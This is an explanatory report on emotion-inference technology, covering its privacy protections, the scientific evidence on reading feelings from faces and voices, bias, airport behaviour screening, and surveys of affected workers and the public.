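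Repeated reports are another weakness. If the devices make a new random choice every day and one of them reports "stressed" five days in a row, the odds that the employee is stressed can rise by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. The manager's 10% suspicion becomes about 96%, assuming the employee's state didn't change during the week. A device could make one random choice and repeat it all month, but then it couldn't show that anyone's stress had changed. Differential privacy is least suited to following changes in small teams, which is usually why employers want these reports.

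### Models that decline to answer

In Google's emotion-labelling example, the model had no "cannot tell" option. Developers can add one by setting a minimum score for giving a label. If the minimum were 80%, the face that scored 49% for anger would get no label.

Developers should base the threshold on evidence. They can run the model on conversations that people have already labelled and find the confidence level above which its error rate stays below a chosen limit. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) applies a method of this type to software that predicts when a speaker's emotion is about to change. The method kept the average error at or below the target in all twelve configurations tested.

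The software achieved this by answering less often. On the hardest set of conversations, it gave far fewer answers and missed far more of the real changes. One language model's stated confidence did not indicate when it was right, though another model's did. A company that screens a chatbot's answers only by asking how sure it is may therefore get a worthless filter.

Software that declines to label people when it is unsure protects them from some of the worst guesses and gives supervisors fewer labels to misuse. The analysis is still just as intrusive, because the software has to examine everyone before it can decide whom to leave unlabelled. The error rate is also measured against human labellers' judgments, and it holds only for conversations like those used to set the threshold. The threshold wouldn't protect a deaf employee if the software was confidently wrong about them because the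 labelled examples included no deaf people.

### Harm without a name

Even perfect anonymity doesn't protect a group from decisions made about it. In 2011 the navigation company TomTom apologised after learning that Dutch police had used its anonymous, combined data on drivers' speeds to decide where to put speed cameras. The police didn't need to know who had been speeding. In 2018 observers noticed that a public map of combined exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases, because soldiers had been jogging around them.

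Neither case involved emotions, but a stress report could work the same way. If a warehouse's night shift is 30% more stressed than its day shift, a manager might respond by hiring more people, or by closing the shift before anybody complains to a union. Burger King's friendliness score for a whole restaurant likewise gives a manager information to act on without rating any individual.

Differential privacy ensures that one person's data makes little difference to the result, but the result can still be bad for everyone in the group, including people who refused to take part. In small groups, the noise can also do harm. If nobody in a team of eight is stressed, the noisy devices described above will still produce an estimate that 25% or more are stressed about a third of the time. A manager who ranks 30 such teams would be punishing or rewarding many of them for random noise.

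A minimum group size therefore needs a rule about use as well, and so does an advertising screen that keeps only counts.

### What an exposed person can check

A camera that deletes its recordings looks the same as one that keeps them. People being recorded have to rely on what the operator tells them, and the operator may be wrong, as Cadillac Fairview was about the face data collected through its shopping-centre map displays.

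An operator can also weaken a real protection. MIRAGE has a setting for how strongly it alters the movement. The operator can turn it down without retraining the software, and people walking past would not notice. A lower setting makes the data work better with existing analysis tools but also makes people easier to identify.

Publishing the code helps experts find flaws, though only 18 of the 50 defence papers in the headset review came with public code, data or other materials. Publishing it doesn't prove that a particular camera runs that version. People can more easily check something physical, such as a shutter over the lens or a pressure mat in place of a camera. They can also protect themselves before the sensor records anything, for example by wearing footwear that changes their walk. This is the only type of protection that works against the device's maker, but only three of the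 50 papers study it, and it puts the effort and discomfort on the person being observed.

For most systems, then, somebody has to inspect the design on the public's behalf. The Canadian commissioners found the face data because they had the power to demand the supplier's database. Inspection is still necessary when a system is designed well, although engineers are right that good design leaves an inspector less to worry about.

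### The IEEE standard on emulated empathy

An inspector also needs something to compare the design with. The most relevant voluntary standard is the *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, usually known as IEEE 7014. IEEE, an international engineering association, published it in June 2024, five years after the project was approved. It covers systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states, and it is free to read. The group behind the standard used the word "emulated" because they don't claim that machines can feel empathy.

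During the drafting, the group worked on privacy, meaningful consent and limits on the use of data, according to IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?* It didn't try to settle which uses are right and wrong. Ben Bland, who chaired the group and previously worked at a start-up that estimated people's moods from bodily signals, explained the approach in Pondering AI's *Artificial Empathy with Ben Bland*. From a system's first design until its retirement, developers and deployers should disclose what it is for, what it is likely to be capable of and why they made their choices, so that others can hold them to those statements. Bland worries that a list of forbidden uses creates "potential get outs".

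Written disclosure would help with verification, because a supplier that has stated what its camera stores can be caught if the camera stores something else. It would do much less to limit what companies do. An employer could presumably explain fully and honestly why it scores its staff for stress, and continue scoring them.

*Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025) argues that voluntary standards can usefully complement legislation, particularly for systems that respond to people's feelings without being designed to. General-purpose chatbots are one example. IEEE has since approved an extension for AI companions and assistants, the *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), known as IEEE 7014.1. It contains 29 recommendations, including respect for the privacy of emotional and biometric signals, according to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard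 for AI companions*. The lab, which supported the work, says regulators can cite the document and companies can audit themselves against it.

The weak point of IEEE's 2024 standard is adoption. IEEE's pages on it name no adopters, and no company appears to have publicly declared that its products conform. Some companies may follow the standard without saying so, but workers and passers-by can't rely on a commitment that nobody has announced. The IEEE P7014 Working Group has held no official meetings since it published the standard.

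## Whether feelings and intentions can be inferred reliably

The arguments for banning emotion inference and for permitting it for certain purposes both depend partly on how well it works. Psychologists have debated since the 1960s how much a face shows about what a person feels, but many companies sell software as if the question were settled.

### The theory of universal expressions

Paul Ekman, who helped devise the action units that face-analysis software measures, held that a few emotions each have their own evolved facial expression, which people everywhere make and recognise. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In this theory, an angry person may suppress a scowl out of politeness or make only part of it, but each emotion still has a core pattern from which an observer can infer it.

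The best-known evidence is about whether people recognize emotions in faces. Ekman and his colleagues showed photographs of faces to people in many countries, including the Fore of Papua New Guinea, who had little contact with outsiders, and asked them to match each face to an emotion word or a short story. Most people chose the match the theory predicts, and other researchers have replicated this result many times. In 1999, Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner let people in India and the United States describe faces in their own words, and still found agreement on many of them.

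In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for the "common view" that people's emotions can be read from their facial movements. They argue that much of the agreement about which emotion a face shows comes from asking participants to match faces to a list of words. A person who has to pick one of six emotion words for a scowl can't answer "puzzled" or "determined", though people do give those answers when researchers offer them. In some early studies, a participant who said the woman in a photograph was "just looking" had to give an emotion word instead.

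Later researchers asked Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, to label Ekman's photographs of the Fore, and their labels matched his no more often than expected by chance. The islanders interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, although it is supposed to show fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* likewise found little evidence in northern Tanzania that emotions are universally recognized.

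### How often angry people scowl

Recognition studies show what viewers believe about faces, but software that claims to infer feelings depends on how people's faces actually move when they feel something. Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of 76 studies in which people made the expected expression in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's lead author, told the Waisman Center (2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* puts the figure at 30%, and an article on Pocket puts it at about 35%, counting partial scowls. At any of these rates, software that looks for scowls would miss most anger.

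A system that infers anger from scowls would find anger that isn't there, because people also scowl when they concentrate. Suppose an employee is angry 5% of the time, and scowls in 30% of angry moments and 10% of other moments. Out of 1,000 moments, 50 are angry and produce 15 scowls, while the other 950 produce 95. Only 15 of the 110 scowls, or 14%, come from anger. The 10% is invented because most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion, which is the number a company most needs if it wants to infer anger from scowls.

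Smiles are also an unreliable sign of happiness. Many people regard a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. In one study in the review, only 8 of 55 judo fighters smiled this way just after winning a match, and all eight were interacting with somebody at the time.

Emotions are also hard to infer reliably from wearable sensors. When a person is angry, the electrical conductance of their skin can rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises with other emotions. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measurement, or combination of measurements, that reliably identifies one emotion.

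Some researchers argue that facial movements can convey meaning, but that the meaning depends on where the person is, who else is there, what has just happened and how that person usually behaves. A lowered brow probably means something different over a tax form than in an argument. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* supports this view with photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency, and viewers judged the photographs differently when they learned the scenario.

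### The defenders' reply

In a later analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found the full predicted expression in 13% of cases and a full or partial one in 23%. The correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed it was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably come with their predicted expressions.

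*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals (2023)* draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The reply points out that the association is up to one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology. It also objects to some choices about which studies to count, such as leaving studies of amusement out of the main analysis of happiness, and argues that a fuller selection would have produced larger effects.

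Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings and faces are connected, but it is of little use for judging one person, which is what an employer does when scoring a named employee. At that correlation, estimating a person's anger from the strength of their scowl reduces the typical error by only about 5% compared with guessing the average for everybody, since √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95.

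Other defenders have given up the six categories. *Mapping the Passions*, which appeared alongside the Barrett review, argues that testing six emotions doesn't show what faces can reveal in general. It says researchers should instead use large datasets and machine learning to map many shades of expression in the face, body and voice. A later paper by Keltner, Jeffrey Brooks and Alan Cowen describes more than 20 kinds of emotion that blend into one another. Hume AI, which features that paper on its website, sells audio models and so has a commercial interest in the theory.

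Cowen and colleagues have some striking evidence for their view. In a 2020 study whose abstract MindBlog (2020) reproduces, they applied machine learning to about six million real-world video clips to see whether particular expressions go with particular occasions, such as weddings and sports competitions. They found similar associations across much of the world. Such video is much closer to everyday life than posed photographs are. But the study links expressions to occasions rather than to feelings, and people at a happy occasion such as a wedding can be miserable.

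The newer theory also gives little support to much of the software on sale, which labels each emotion as happy, sad, angry or neutral. If emotions blend and context matters, a single label describes them poorly.

### How current models do

Software measures facial movements better than it infers feelings from them. According to Barrett and colleagues, programs agreed with expert coders about facial movements more than 90% of the time when faces were well lit and seen from the front, but less than 83% of the time on everyday images in a 2017 competition. The researchers suggest calling these products detectors of facial movement.

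General-purpose models can use context, which older face classifiers couldn't. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) tested whether this helps. Online observers watched 36 videos of people building and painting a bird feeder while a robot fetched things for them, and described each person's emotions in a sentence or two. Descriptions from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average similarity of 0.86 to the observers' descriptions, where 1 would mean identical in meaning. A combination of an older face classifier and an object detector scored 0.77, and tended to report negative emotions where observers saw concentration.

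Most of Gemini's advantage over the older classifier came from describing the scene. When the researchers made it pick one of seven emotion labels, its choices matched the observers' descriptions only slightly better than the classifier's, and the difference could have been chance. Gemini's language was also too positive, while the older classifier's was too negative. On a scale from −1 for negative to 1 for positive language, Gemini's output was on average 0.58 above the observers' descriptions and the older classifier's was 0.43 below them, so Gemini was no more accurate on this measure.

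*Mind the Motions*, the test built on a dictionary of body language, has human scores for comparison. The figures for OpenAI's o1 are as follows.

| Task | Psychologists | Non-experts | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a given cue appears in a clip | 89.0% | 92.0% | 45.0% |
| Choose the meaning of a meaningful cue | 76.3% | 63.3% | 64.9% |
| Recognise that a movement has no particular meaning | 86.3% | 73.3% | 50.6% |
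| Choose the next line of dialogue | 90.0% | 83.3% | 95.7% |

The model did worse than a coin toss at detecting whether a cue was present, but it beat the psychologists at choosing the next line. It had the script for that task, so it may have done well mostly by reading. It matched non-experts at interpreting cues that meant something, but did poorly on movements that meant nothing. Smaller models did even worse on those movements, and one never gave the right answer. Misreading such movements is the main concern for someone on camera, because most fidgeting in a working day probably means nothing.

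Current models would probably score higher than those Lee and colleagues tested. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models (2026)* lists more than a dozen newer tests of emotion in images, voices and video. One of them, MME-Emotion, has 6,500 questions that combine sound, pictures and text. In its first results, published in August 2025, the best model scored 39.3% on recognising emotions. That figure will have risen too, but the meaning of a higher score depends on where the test's correct answers come from.

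### Felt emotion and observers' labels

In most of these tests, as in *Mind the Motions*, an answer is correct if it matches what other people thought. The observers in the bird-feeder study watched strangers on video. FERBench, a test with 11,072 images, draws on collections such as AffectNet and RAF-DB, in which people labelled photographs.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast clips that listeners had rated for how excited and how positive the speaker sounded. They then tested the models on recordings of people talking alone, comparing the predictions with the ratings these speakers gave their own feelings straight afterwards. On their measure of agreement, 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is no agreement.

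The voice model's estimates of how excited speakers were agreed fairly well with outside listeners' ratings (0.48), but barely at all with the speakers' own ratings (0.03). On whether the feeling was positive or negative, most models' agreement with the speakers' own ratings was about 0.3.

Human listeners did no better. Their agreement with the speakers was around zero or slightly below for excitement and about 0.3 for positivity. The models had learned from listeners, so they reproduced what listeners can and can't hear. More training data of the same kind would make them better at imitating listeners, but may not make them better at inferring what the speaker feels.

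El-Tawil and colleagues also found that agreement on positive and negative feeling rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when people talked about something that mattered to them personally. The best results came from language models that analysed transcripts. One of those models had also judged which passages were personally significant, so the finding needs checking with human judges. If it holds, emotion inference works best on the conversations that people have most reason to keep private, and it relies mainly on their words.

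Other recent studies had similar results. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz (2025)* compared customers' labels for their own messages to a service desk with those of independent annotators. Agreement averaged 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and some customers who reported annoyance seemed neutral to the annotators. *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection (2025)* recorded people's eye movements as they watched actors. Software predicted the emotion viewers saw in the actor more accurately than the emotion they felt themselves.

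Self-reports are an imperfect standard too. People can misremember a feeling, lack a word for it or fail to notice it. In another dataset that El-Tawil and colleagues used, performers in acted conversations rated their own emotions after watching the recordings, and agreed with outside observers much more closely. Perhaps watching helped them remember, but it also put them in the position of an observer, so their ratings may be weaker evidence of what they had felt at the time.

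These results suggest that software may be able to estimate whether a call-centre agent *sounds* irritated to customers, which an employer has a legitimate interest in knowing. But neither the software nor the people it learned from have shown that they can tell from this whether the agent *is* angry.

### Errors that fall unevenly

An average error rate also does not show which people are misread most often. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran the official photographs of 400 professional basketball players from the 2016–17 season through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Official portraits suit this comparison because the players pose in similar conditions for the same purpose.

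Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players on average, even when Rhue compared players who were smiling to the same degree. Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, almost the same smile score, but it rated Collison's expression 27% angry and Hayward's 0.13%. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, though the difference shrank as smiles widened.

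The players never said what they were feeling, so the study can't show which labels were wrong. Its finding of bias doesn't depend on this, because the services treated similar smiles differently. The study also doesn't show how current products would behave. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw emotion inference from its service, and nobody can assume that a newer model has the same bias or that it has none.

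Accuracy can vary by age as well as race. In *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (2021), Eugenia Kim and colleagues tested four commercial systems on faces of different ages and found that they generally did worst on older adults. Wrinkles and folds can look like movement, and training photographs tend to include fewer old people.

Human labels may also pass on prejudice. Amy Halberstadt and colleagues reported in 2020 that prospective teachers were more likely to mistake other expressions for anger on the faces of Black children than on those of white children. If people who make this mistake label the training photographs, software can learn it, and a test that uses their labels as the answer key will count it as correct. High agreement with annotators therefore doesn't rule out bias. A company would have to compare groups directly, as Rhue did, and ideally ask the people in the pictures what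 they felt.

### Officers who watched for hostile intent

Later events can sometimes show whether somebody had a hostile intention, as they can with a predicted fight. The largest programme to try inferring such intentions from behaviour relied on human observers. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing the programme, called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), in October 2003, according to *Aviation Security* (2010), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. Officers watched passengers at airport checkpoints for signs of stress, fear or deception, such as how they swallowed and how wide their eyes were open, and picked some of them for extra screening.

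TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme by the time of the auditors' next report. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) drew on four reviews covering more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance or only slightly better. Of 25 officers the auditors interviewed, 21 said some of the signs were subjective. The share of passengers whom officers referred for screening varied a lot from airport to airport, more than one would expect if all officers applied the same rules.

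The Department of Homeland Security reported in a 2011 study that TSA's SPOT programme was better than random selection at finding high-risk passengers, such as people with forged documents. But the officers knew which passengers had been picked at random and might have searched them less carefully. The airports also joined the study at different times, so the comparison mixed different seasons and passengers.

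After the 2013 audit, TSA cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and sent the auditors 178 sources to support the shorter list. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), 137 of these were items such as news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Only three sources provided valid evidence, and they supported eight of the 36 signs. TSA ended the stand-alone programme in the 2017 fiscal year and moved about 2,660 officers to ordinary screening.

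The department had disputed the auditors' analysis, and TSA replied that dozens of other countries, including Israel and the United Kingdom, used similar methods, according to The Fiscal Times. Such wide use shows that security services believe in the method. The auditors showed a lack of evidence that it works, which is weaker than proof that it doesn't, but it was reasonable to expect some evidence after ten years and $900 million.

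Software could apply one rule at every airport, which would remove the inconsistency between officers, and it might notice patterns that people miss. But it needs examples to learn from, and real attackers are far too rare to supply them, so developers have to use substitutes. In a 2018 test, the lie detector for the iBorderCtrl border project was right about three-quarters of the time on 32 volunteers who played truthful or deceptive travellers. A volunteer asked to lie has little to fear from being caught, while an honest traveller with an expiring visa may be terrified. If developers instead trained the software on officers' past referrals, it would learn whom officers found suspicious. The Washington Examiner's *Watchdog* reported the ACLU's warning that the officers' programme risked racial and religious profiling, and software trained on its records could continue any such profiling.

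### Ten hostile travellers in 100,000

Hostile travellers are far rarer than agitated bus drivers, so false alarms are a bigger problem when screening for them, even with a very good detector. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 travellers at an airport have hostile intentions, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. That would be far better than anything the auditors found.

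| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not hostile | about 5,000 | about 94,990 | 99,990 |

The detector flags about 5,009 travellers, of whom nine, or about 0.2%, are hostile. A company could still advertise it as "90% accurate", and a guard who heard that might assume that nine out of ten alerts were right.

The detector does better than chance. Nine of the 5,009 travellers it flags are hostile, whereas a random selection of the same size would include 0.5 on average. If the extra check is brief and polite, using the detector could be worthwhile. But at ten minutes each, the checks would take about 835 hours of staff time, and officers would find nothing in more than 99.8% of them, so they might well stop looking carefully. For half the alerts to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than one innocent traveller in 11,000.

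A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 5,009 people and its errors were independent, about eight hostile travellers and 250 others would remain, so around 3% of those flagged twice would be hostile. In practice, if one detector flags someone for looking nervous, the next probably will too, particularly after that person has been pulled out of a queue.

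Unequal error rates make matters worse for some groups. If a fifth of the travellers belong to a minority whom the detector wrongly flags 10% of the time, against 3.75% for everyone else, the overall rate is still 5%. But the minority receives 2,000 of the 5,000 false alarms, or 40%. An audit of the overall rate alone would not reveal this disparity.

A detector's alerts are more often right when the event it looks for is more common. If one shopper in 100 steals something, a detector with the same error rates would be right in about 15% of its alerts. That is still too low to justify accusing anybody, but a shop could quickly check whether its own figures were better, because stolen goods can be counted, unlike hostile intentions that are never acted on.

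### What better accuracy would settle

Even if these scientific problems were solved, the argument about inner life would remain, because a correct label can expose what somebody wanted to keep private, and a more accurate system can expose more.

In a hypothetical call centre with 1,000 agents, 100 are depressed. A poor system that detects 60% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the others exposes 60 people and mislabels 180. A much better system that detects 95% and wrongly flags 2% exposes 95 and mislabels 18. Agents who aren't depressed are better off with the second system, but those hiding depression from their manager are more likely to be found out, and the system's reputation for accuracy makes it harder for them to deny it.

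Improving accuracy may also require more monitoring. Barrett and colleagues suggest that researchers could learn to identify emotions by following individuals through many situations and recording their faces, posture, gait, voices, heart activity and surroundings, including who is with them. This is reasonable for volunteers in a study, but an employer who used the same method to fix an unreliable face scanner would have to monitor nearly everything its staff did all day.

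In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed a legal test that considers more than accuracy. They argued that European data protection law gives people more control over the data they provide than over the conclusions others draw from it. Their proposed right would apply to high-risk inferences, which are hard to verify and either invade privacy or could damage a reputation. An emotion score in a personnel file fits that description.

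Before using such an inference, an organisation would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could later challenge the inference as unreasonable. In the phone shop, the supplier could address the last requirement by improving the software that labelled the clerk "sad". But better software would not show that a recording of a billing dispute is an acceptable source of information about the clerk's mood, or that the mood belongs in a monthly review.

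The proposal's weak point is that somebody has to decide what is "acceptable". The organisation would write the first justification, and people who never learn of an inference can't challenge it. The EU has not enacted the right in this form. For workplaces, the AI Act's ban settles the question in advance, so employees don't have to dispute each score.

Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that better measurement could not, even in principle, make a machine the final authority on what an emotion means. If six of ten annotators label a clip "angry" and four label it "frustrated", hiring 1,000 more will give a better estimate of the split but won't remove it if the clip is truly ambiguous. More data therefore reduces only some of the uncertainty, and Inoshita shows that a realistic number of annotators is too small to measure the rest well for a single clip.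 A model's high confidence is not evidence that it has overcome this problem.

Inoshita then adds the explicit moral premise that nobody should treat a system's output as authoritative about something the system can't recover. It follows that the person who has the emotion keeps the final say about what it means. Inoshita calls this affective sovereignty, a term Kim (2026) used earlier for a similar principle with an ethical foundation.

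The argument works against a manager who says, "The software is 95% sure you were angry," but it is weaker as a general defence. It defines an emotion's meaning by how annotators label it, and their disagreement doesn't show that the person concerned knows better. Inoshita also accepts that a system may have some limited authority where annotators hardly disagree. Somebody sobbing at a desk would then have less protection than somebody with an unreadable expression, though the person sobbing may have more to lose. Kim's version avoids this problem by leaving the final say with the person even when the prediction is strong, but it can be defended only on moral grounds.

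Better accuracy would remove the objection to some uses but not others. Children who wear smart glasses to learn about expressions mainly need correct labels, and so do drivers who are warned by a camera when they are drowsy. An employer who wants to know how staff feel can already ask them, which gives staff the final say. Researchers also test the software by asking people how they feel. Employees who are asked can keep their feelings private by refusing to answer or by saying they are fine when they aren't, and a manager who finds that unsatisfactory is objecting to their privacy.

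## How observed people are affected

Researchers have asked people what they think of emotion inference much more often than they have measured how it affects them. Most of the direct evidence comes from Nazanin Andalibi's group at the University of Michigan. Andalibi argues for regulating the technology, so it matters how the group chose its participants and worded its questions.

### Fifteen workers

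For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 US workers for about 90 minutes each between June and October 2021. Six said their employers used software to infer their feelings. The other nine imagined that the monitoring they knew about, such as a security camera, could also detect emotions. The researchers recruited people who were aware of workplace monitoring in general, to avoid attracting only opponents of emotion inference, and asked about privacy last.

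The six workers who had been exposed to the technology gave the most useful accounts. A customer service representative described software that whispered a prompt to smile more when she didn't sound perky enough. A teacher said software had analysed her face and voice during remote lessons for her performance metrics, and that her employer warned teachers who expressed themselves the wrong way that they might not be rehired. One call centre monitored agents through their webcams. When one agent's performance review, which included emotion data, suggested dissatisfaction with the job, managers began to doubt whether the agent was "up to the role".

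Only one of the six said his employer had asked for consent. He said that everyone who wanted to keep their job had to sign, and that a colleague who didn't sign had to leave. A healthcare aide described a colleague whose employer asked about her negative mood. The colleague felt forced to explain that she was pregnant, which she hadn't yet announced. Her employer later told her to improve or quit, and she left.

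These accounts show problems that can occur, but 15 interviews aren't enough to establish how common they are. The researchers relied on workers' own answers to decide who was exposed, and didn't examine the software. Some of the six may have misunderstood what it did.

A few participants saw benefits. A production supervisor thought that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents, though she worried that software would misread her face, as people already did. An audit manager thought emotion data could help an employer "build a case" for dismissing someone, a use that probably weakens the case for emotion inference more than most of the complaints do. She had in mind women whose emotions she considered excessive.

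One social worker said she was happy to answer an employer's questions about her feelings if she could choose what to say, but didn't want software studying how she wrote or how her body reacted. She objected to the inference more than to the recording. Technical research has mostly focused on the recording. Chowdhary et al. (2025) reviewed papers on privacy in emotion AI and found that most treated the input data as sensitive, but very few treated the inferred emotion that way.

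### Emotional labour

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" for the work of producing or suppressing feelings to display the ones a job demands. A flight attendant who stays cheerful with a rude passenger is doing it. Psychologists distinguish surface acting (faking the expression) from deep acting (trying to feel the emotion).

Surface acting appears to be more harmful than deep acting. In *On the Costs and Benefits of Emotional Labor* (2011), Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe combined 95 studies and found a correlation of about 0.4 between surface acting and emotional exhaustion. Deep acting had little connection with poor well-being. Most of the studies were surveys, so the correlation may arise because exhausted people fake their emotions more.

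For *Display Rules Versus Display Autonomy* (2007), Lori Goldberg and Alicia Grandey ran a simulated call centre. They told some participants to be enthusiastic and hide their frustration, and let the others express themselves as they liked. The first group reported more exhaustion afterwards and made more mistakes on the order forms. Requiring people to seem cheerful can therefore tire them and lead to more mistakes even when no software monitors their emotions.

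Automated scoring can enforce that demand much more thoroughly than a supervisor can. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 calls a month and a supervisor listens to five. If the agent sounds flat on a bad afternoon, the supervisor probably won't hear it. Software can check all 1,000 calls, including the call straight after one from an abusive customer. Two Black women in the Michigan interviews described having to remain positive with racist customers or patients while software monitored the conversation.

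Roemmich and colleagues also found that workers use emotional labour to protect their privacy. The teacher controlled her face and lowered her voice so that the software wouldn't reveal that she disagreed with a lesson plan. The researchers argue that emotion inference defeats this protection. But software measures facial and vocal expressions much better than it infers feelings, so a convincing performance may well fool it. If so, workers can still hide their feelings, but they have to perform for the whole shift. The teacher said she felt unable even to have negative feelings at work.

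Monitoring emotional work doesn't always harm well-being. *The Effects of Performance Monitoring on Emotional Labor and Well-Being in Call Centers* (2002), by David Holman and colleagues, reports a survey of 347 agents in two British call centres. Agents reported better well-being when monitoring had clear criteria and aimed to help them improve, and worse when it felt intense. Although the study was a survey and the supervisors were people, it supports employers who say that good coaching can be welcome. It gives less support to continuous monitoring by software.

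### Hopes and fears in larger surveys

*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* reports the Michigan group's main survey, in which Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues questioned 395 US adults. Of these, 289 came from a sample matched to the US population by age, sex and race. The other 106 were people of colour, gender minorities and people with experience of mental illness.

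Participants rated their comfort with 28 scenarios in which an employer's software detected emotions from speech and writing or from facial expressions. Each scenario gave a purpose that might appeal to them, such as "diagnosing mental illness in employees earlier than otherwise possible". Participants then described in their own words any benefits and risks they saw, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes.

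| Theme in participants' answers | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| No benefit to them | 32% |
| More awareness of health problems and more support | 30.6% |
| Earlier detection of health problems | 15.9% |
| Help with workload or performance | 15.4% |
| A safer workplace | 10.9% |
| Less biased decisions | 3% |
| Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
| Wrong inferences that employers believe | 36% |
| Unjust decisions about jobs, pay or promotion | 33.4% |
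| Worse performance at work | 8.1% |

The figure for wrong inferences comes from Andalibi's summary in The Conversation. All these percentages count only people who raised a point unprompted, so they probably understate how many would have agreed with it if asked directly. The scenarios suggested benefits and no risks, which may have made people more positive. Even so, almost a third saw no benefit.

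About two-thirds of participants named a possible benefit. One with obsessive-compulsive disorder hoped for a warning before a relapse, and another expected help in coping with bipolar depression. The groups that the researchers considered most at risk made up 83% of those who hoped for more support, compared with 72% of those who saw no benefit. Critics who speak for these groups should take this finding seriously. But most of the hopes depended on a caring employer.

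Some participants expected to refuse jobs that involved emotion inference, while others expected to put on an act. One predicted having to "exert a massive amount of energy masking even when alone in my office". The participant had only imagined such a system, but the prediction matches what the teacher described from experience.

In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi analysed ratings from the same survey project, with 300 people in the representative sample and 385 in the minority sample. The two papers therefore don't independently confirm each other. Participants judged workplace uses more favourably when the purpose was safety, better mental health resources or support for a whole group, and less favourably when it was medical diagnosis. Minority participants worried more about privacy overall but were more positive about uses that could improve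 their access to support.

This somewhat supports the case for permitted purposes, because people care what an inference is for. But participants' ratings were generally unfavourable even when they were told to assume confidentiality and consent, which real workplaces often don't offer.

A later survey of nearly 600 people covered 11 settings, including workplaces, job interviews, public spaces and border control. UMSI's *Feeling unheard* (2025), a university press release, reports that comfort was low in every setting, even health care, where it was highest. People were somewhat more comfortable with software that detected happiness or surprise.

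According to the same release, minorities were less comfortable than others, but people of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except in settings such as public spaces and job interviews. The first statement may refer mainly to other groups, such as people with disabilities. In *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan surveyed 400 students about harms from AI that infers personal data for decisions in education and hiring, and found non-white participants more concerned overall than white ones. These findings don't support the claim that any minority group as a whole welcomes or rejects these tools.

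The Michigan group interviewed 14 job seekers who had gone through interviews with emotion inference. They liked only the convenience of recording their answers remotely at a time that suited them, according to Interactions, and video interviews can offer that without AI.

### What polls ask

National polls usually ask about facial analysis rather than emotion inference from all kinds of nonverbal behaviour. The Pew Research Center polled 11,004 US adults in December 2022 for *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), and 70% opposed employers using facial recognition to analyse employees' facial expressions. The question didn't state a purpose or include the word "emotion", so some respondents may have imagined a safety camera and others a boredom detector. Opposition to using facial recognition to track attendance was much lower, at 45%.

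In June 2019, Pew asked 4,272 US adults whether various uses of facial recognition were acceptable. Only 15% accepted advertisers using it to see how people respond to public advertisements, while 59% accepted the police using it to assess security threats in public spaces. Some groups want to ban both uses, even though most respondents accepted the police use.

British answers were similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, commissioned a YouGov survey of 4,109 people in July 2019 for *Beyond Face Value*. Only 7% supported facial recognition for tracking shoppers and targeting products at them, and 4% for monitoring job candidates' personality traits and mood. An earlier survey, reported in Andrew McStay's *Empathic Media and Advertising* (2016), asked about emotion more directly. About half of the roughly 2,000 UK adults surveyed were "not OK" with companies capturing data about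 their emotions in any form, even anonymously. Younger people were more open to it.

These polls are several years old, and people now talk to AI systems far more than they did in 2019. That familiarity could have made them more or less worried about emotion inference.

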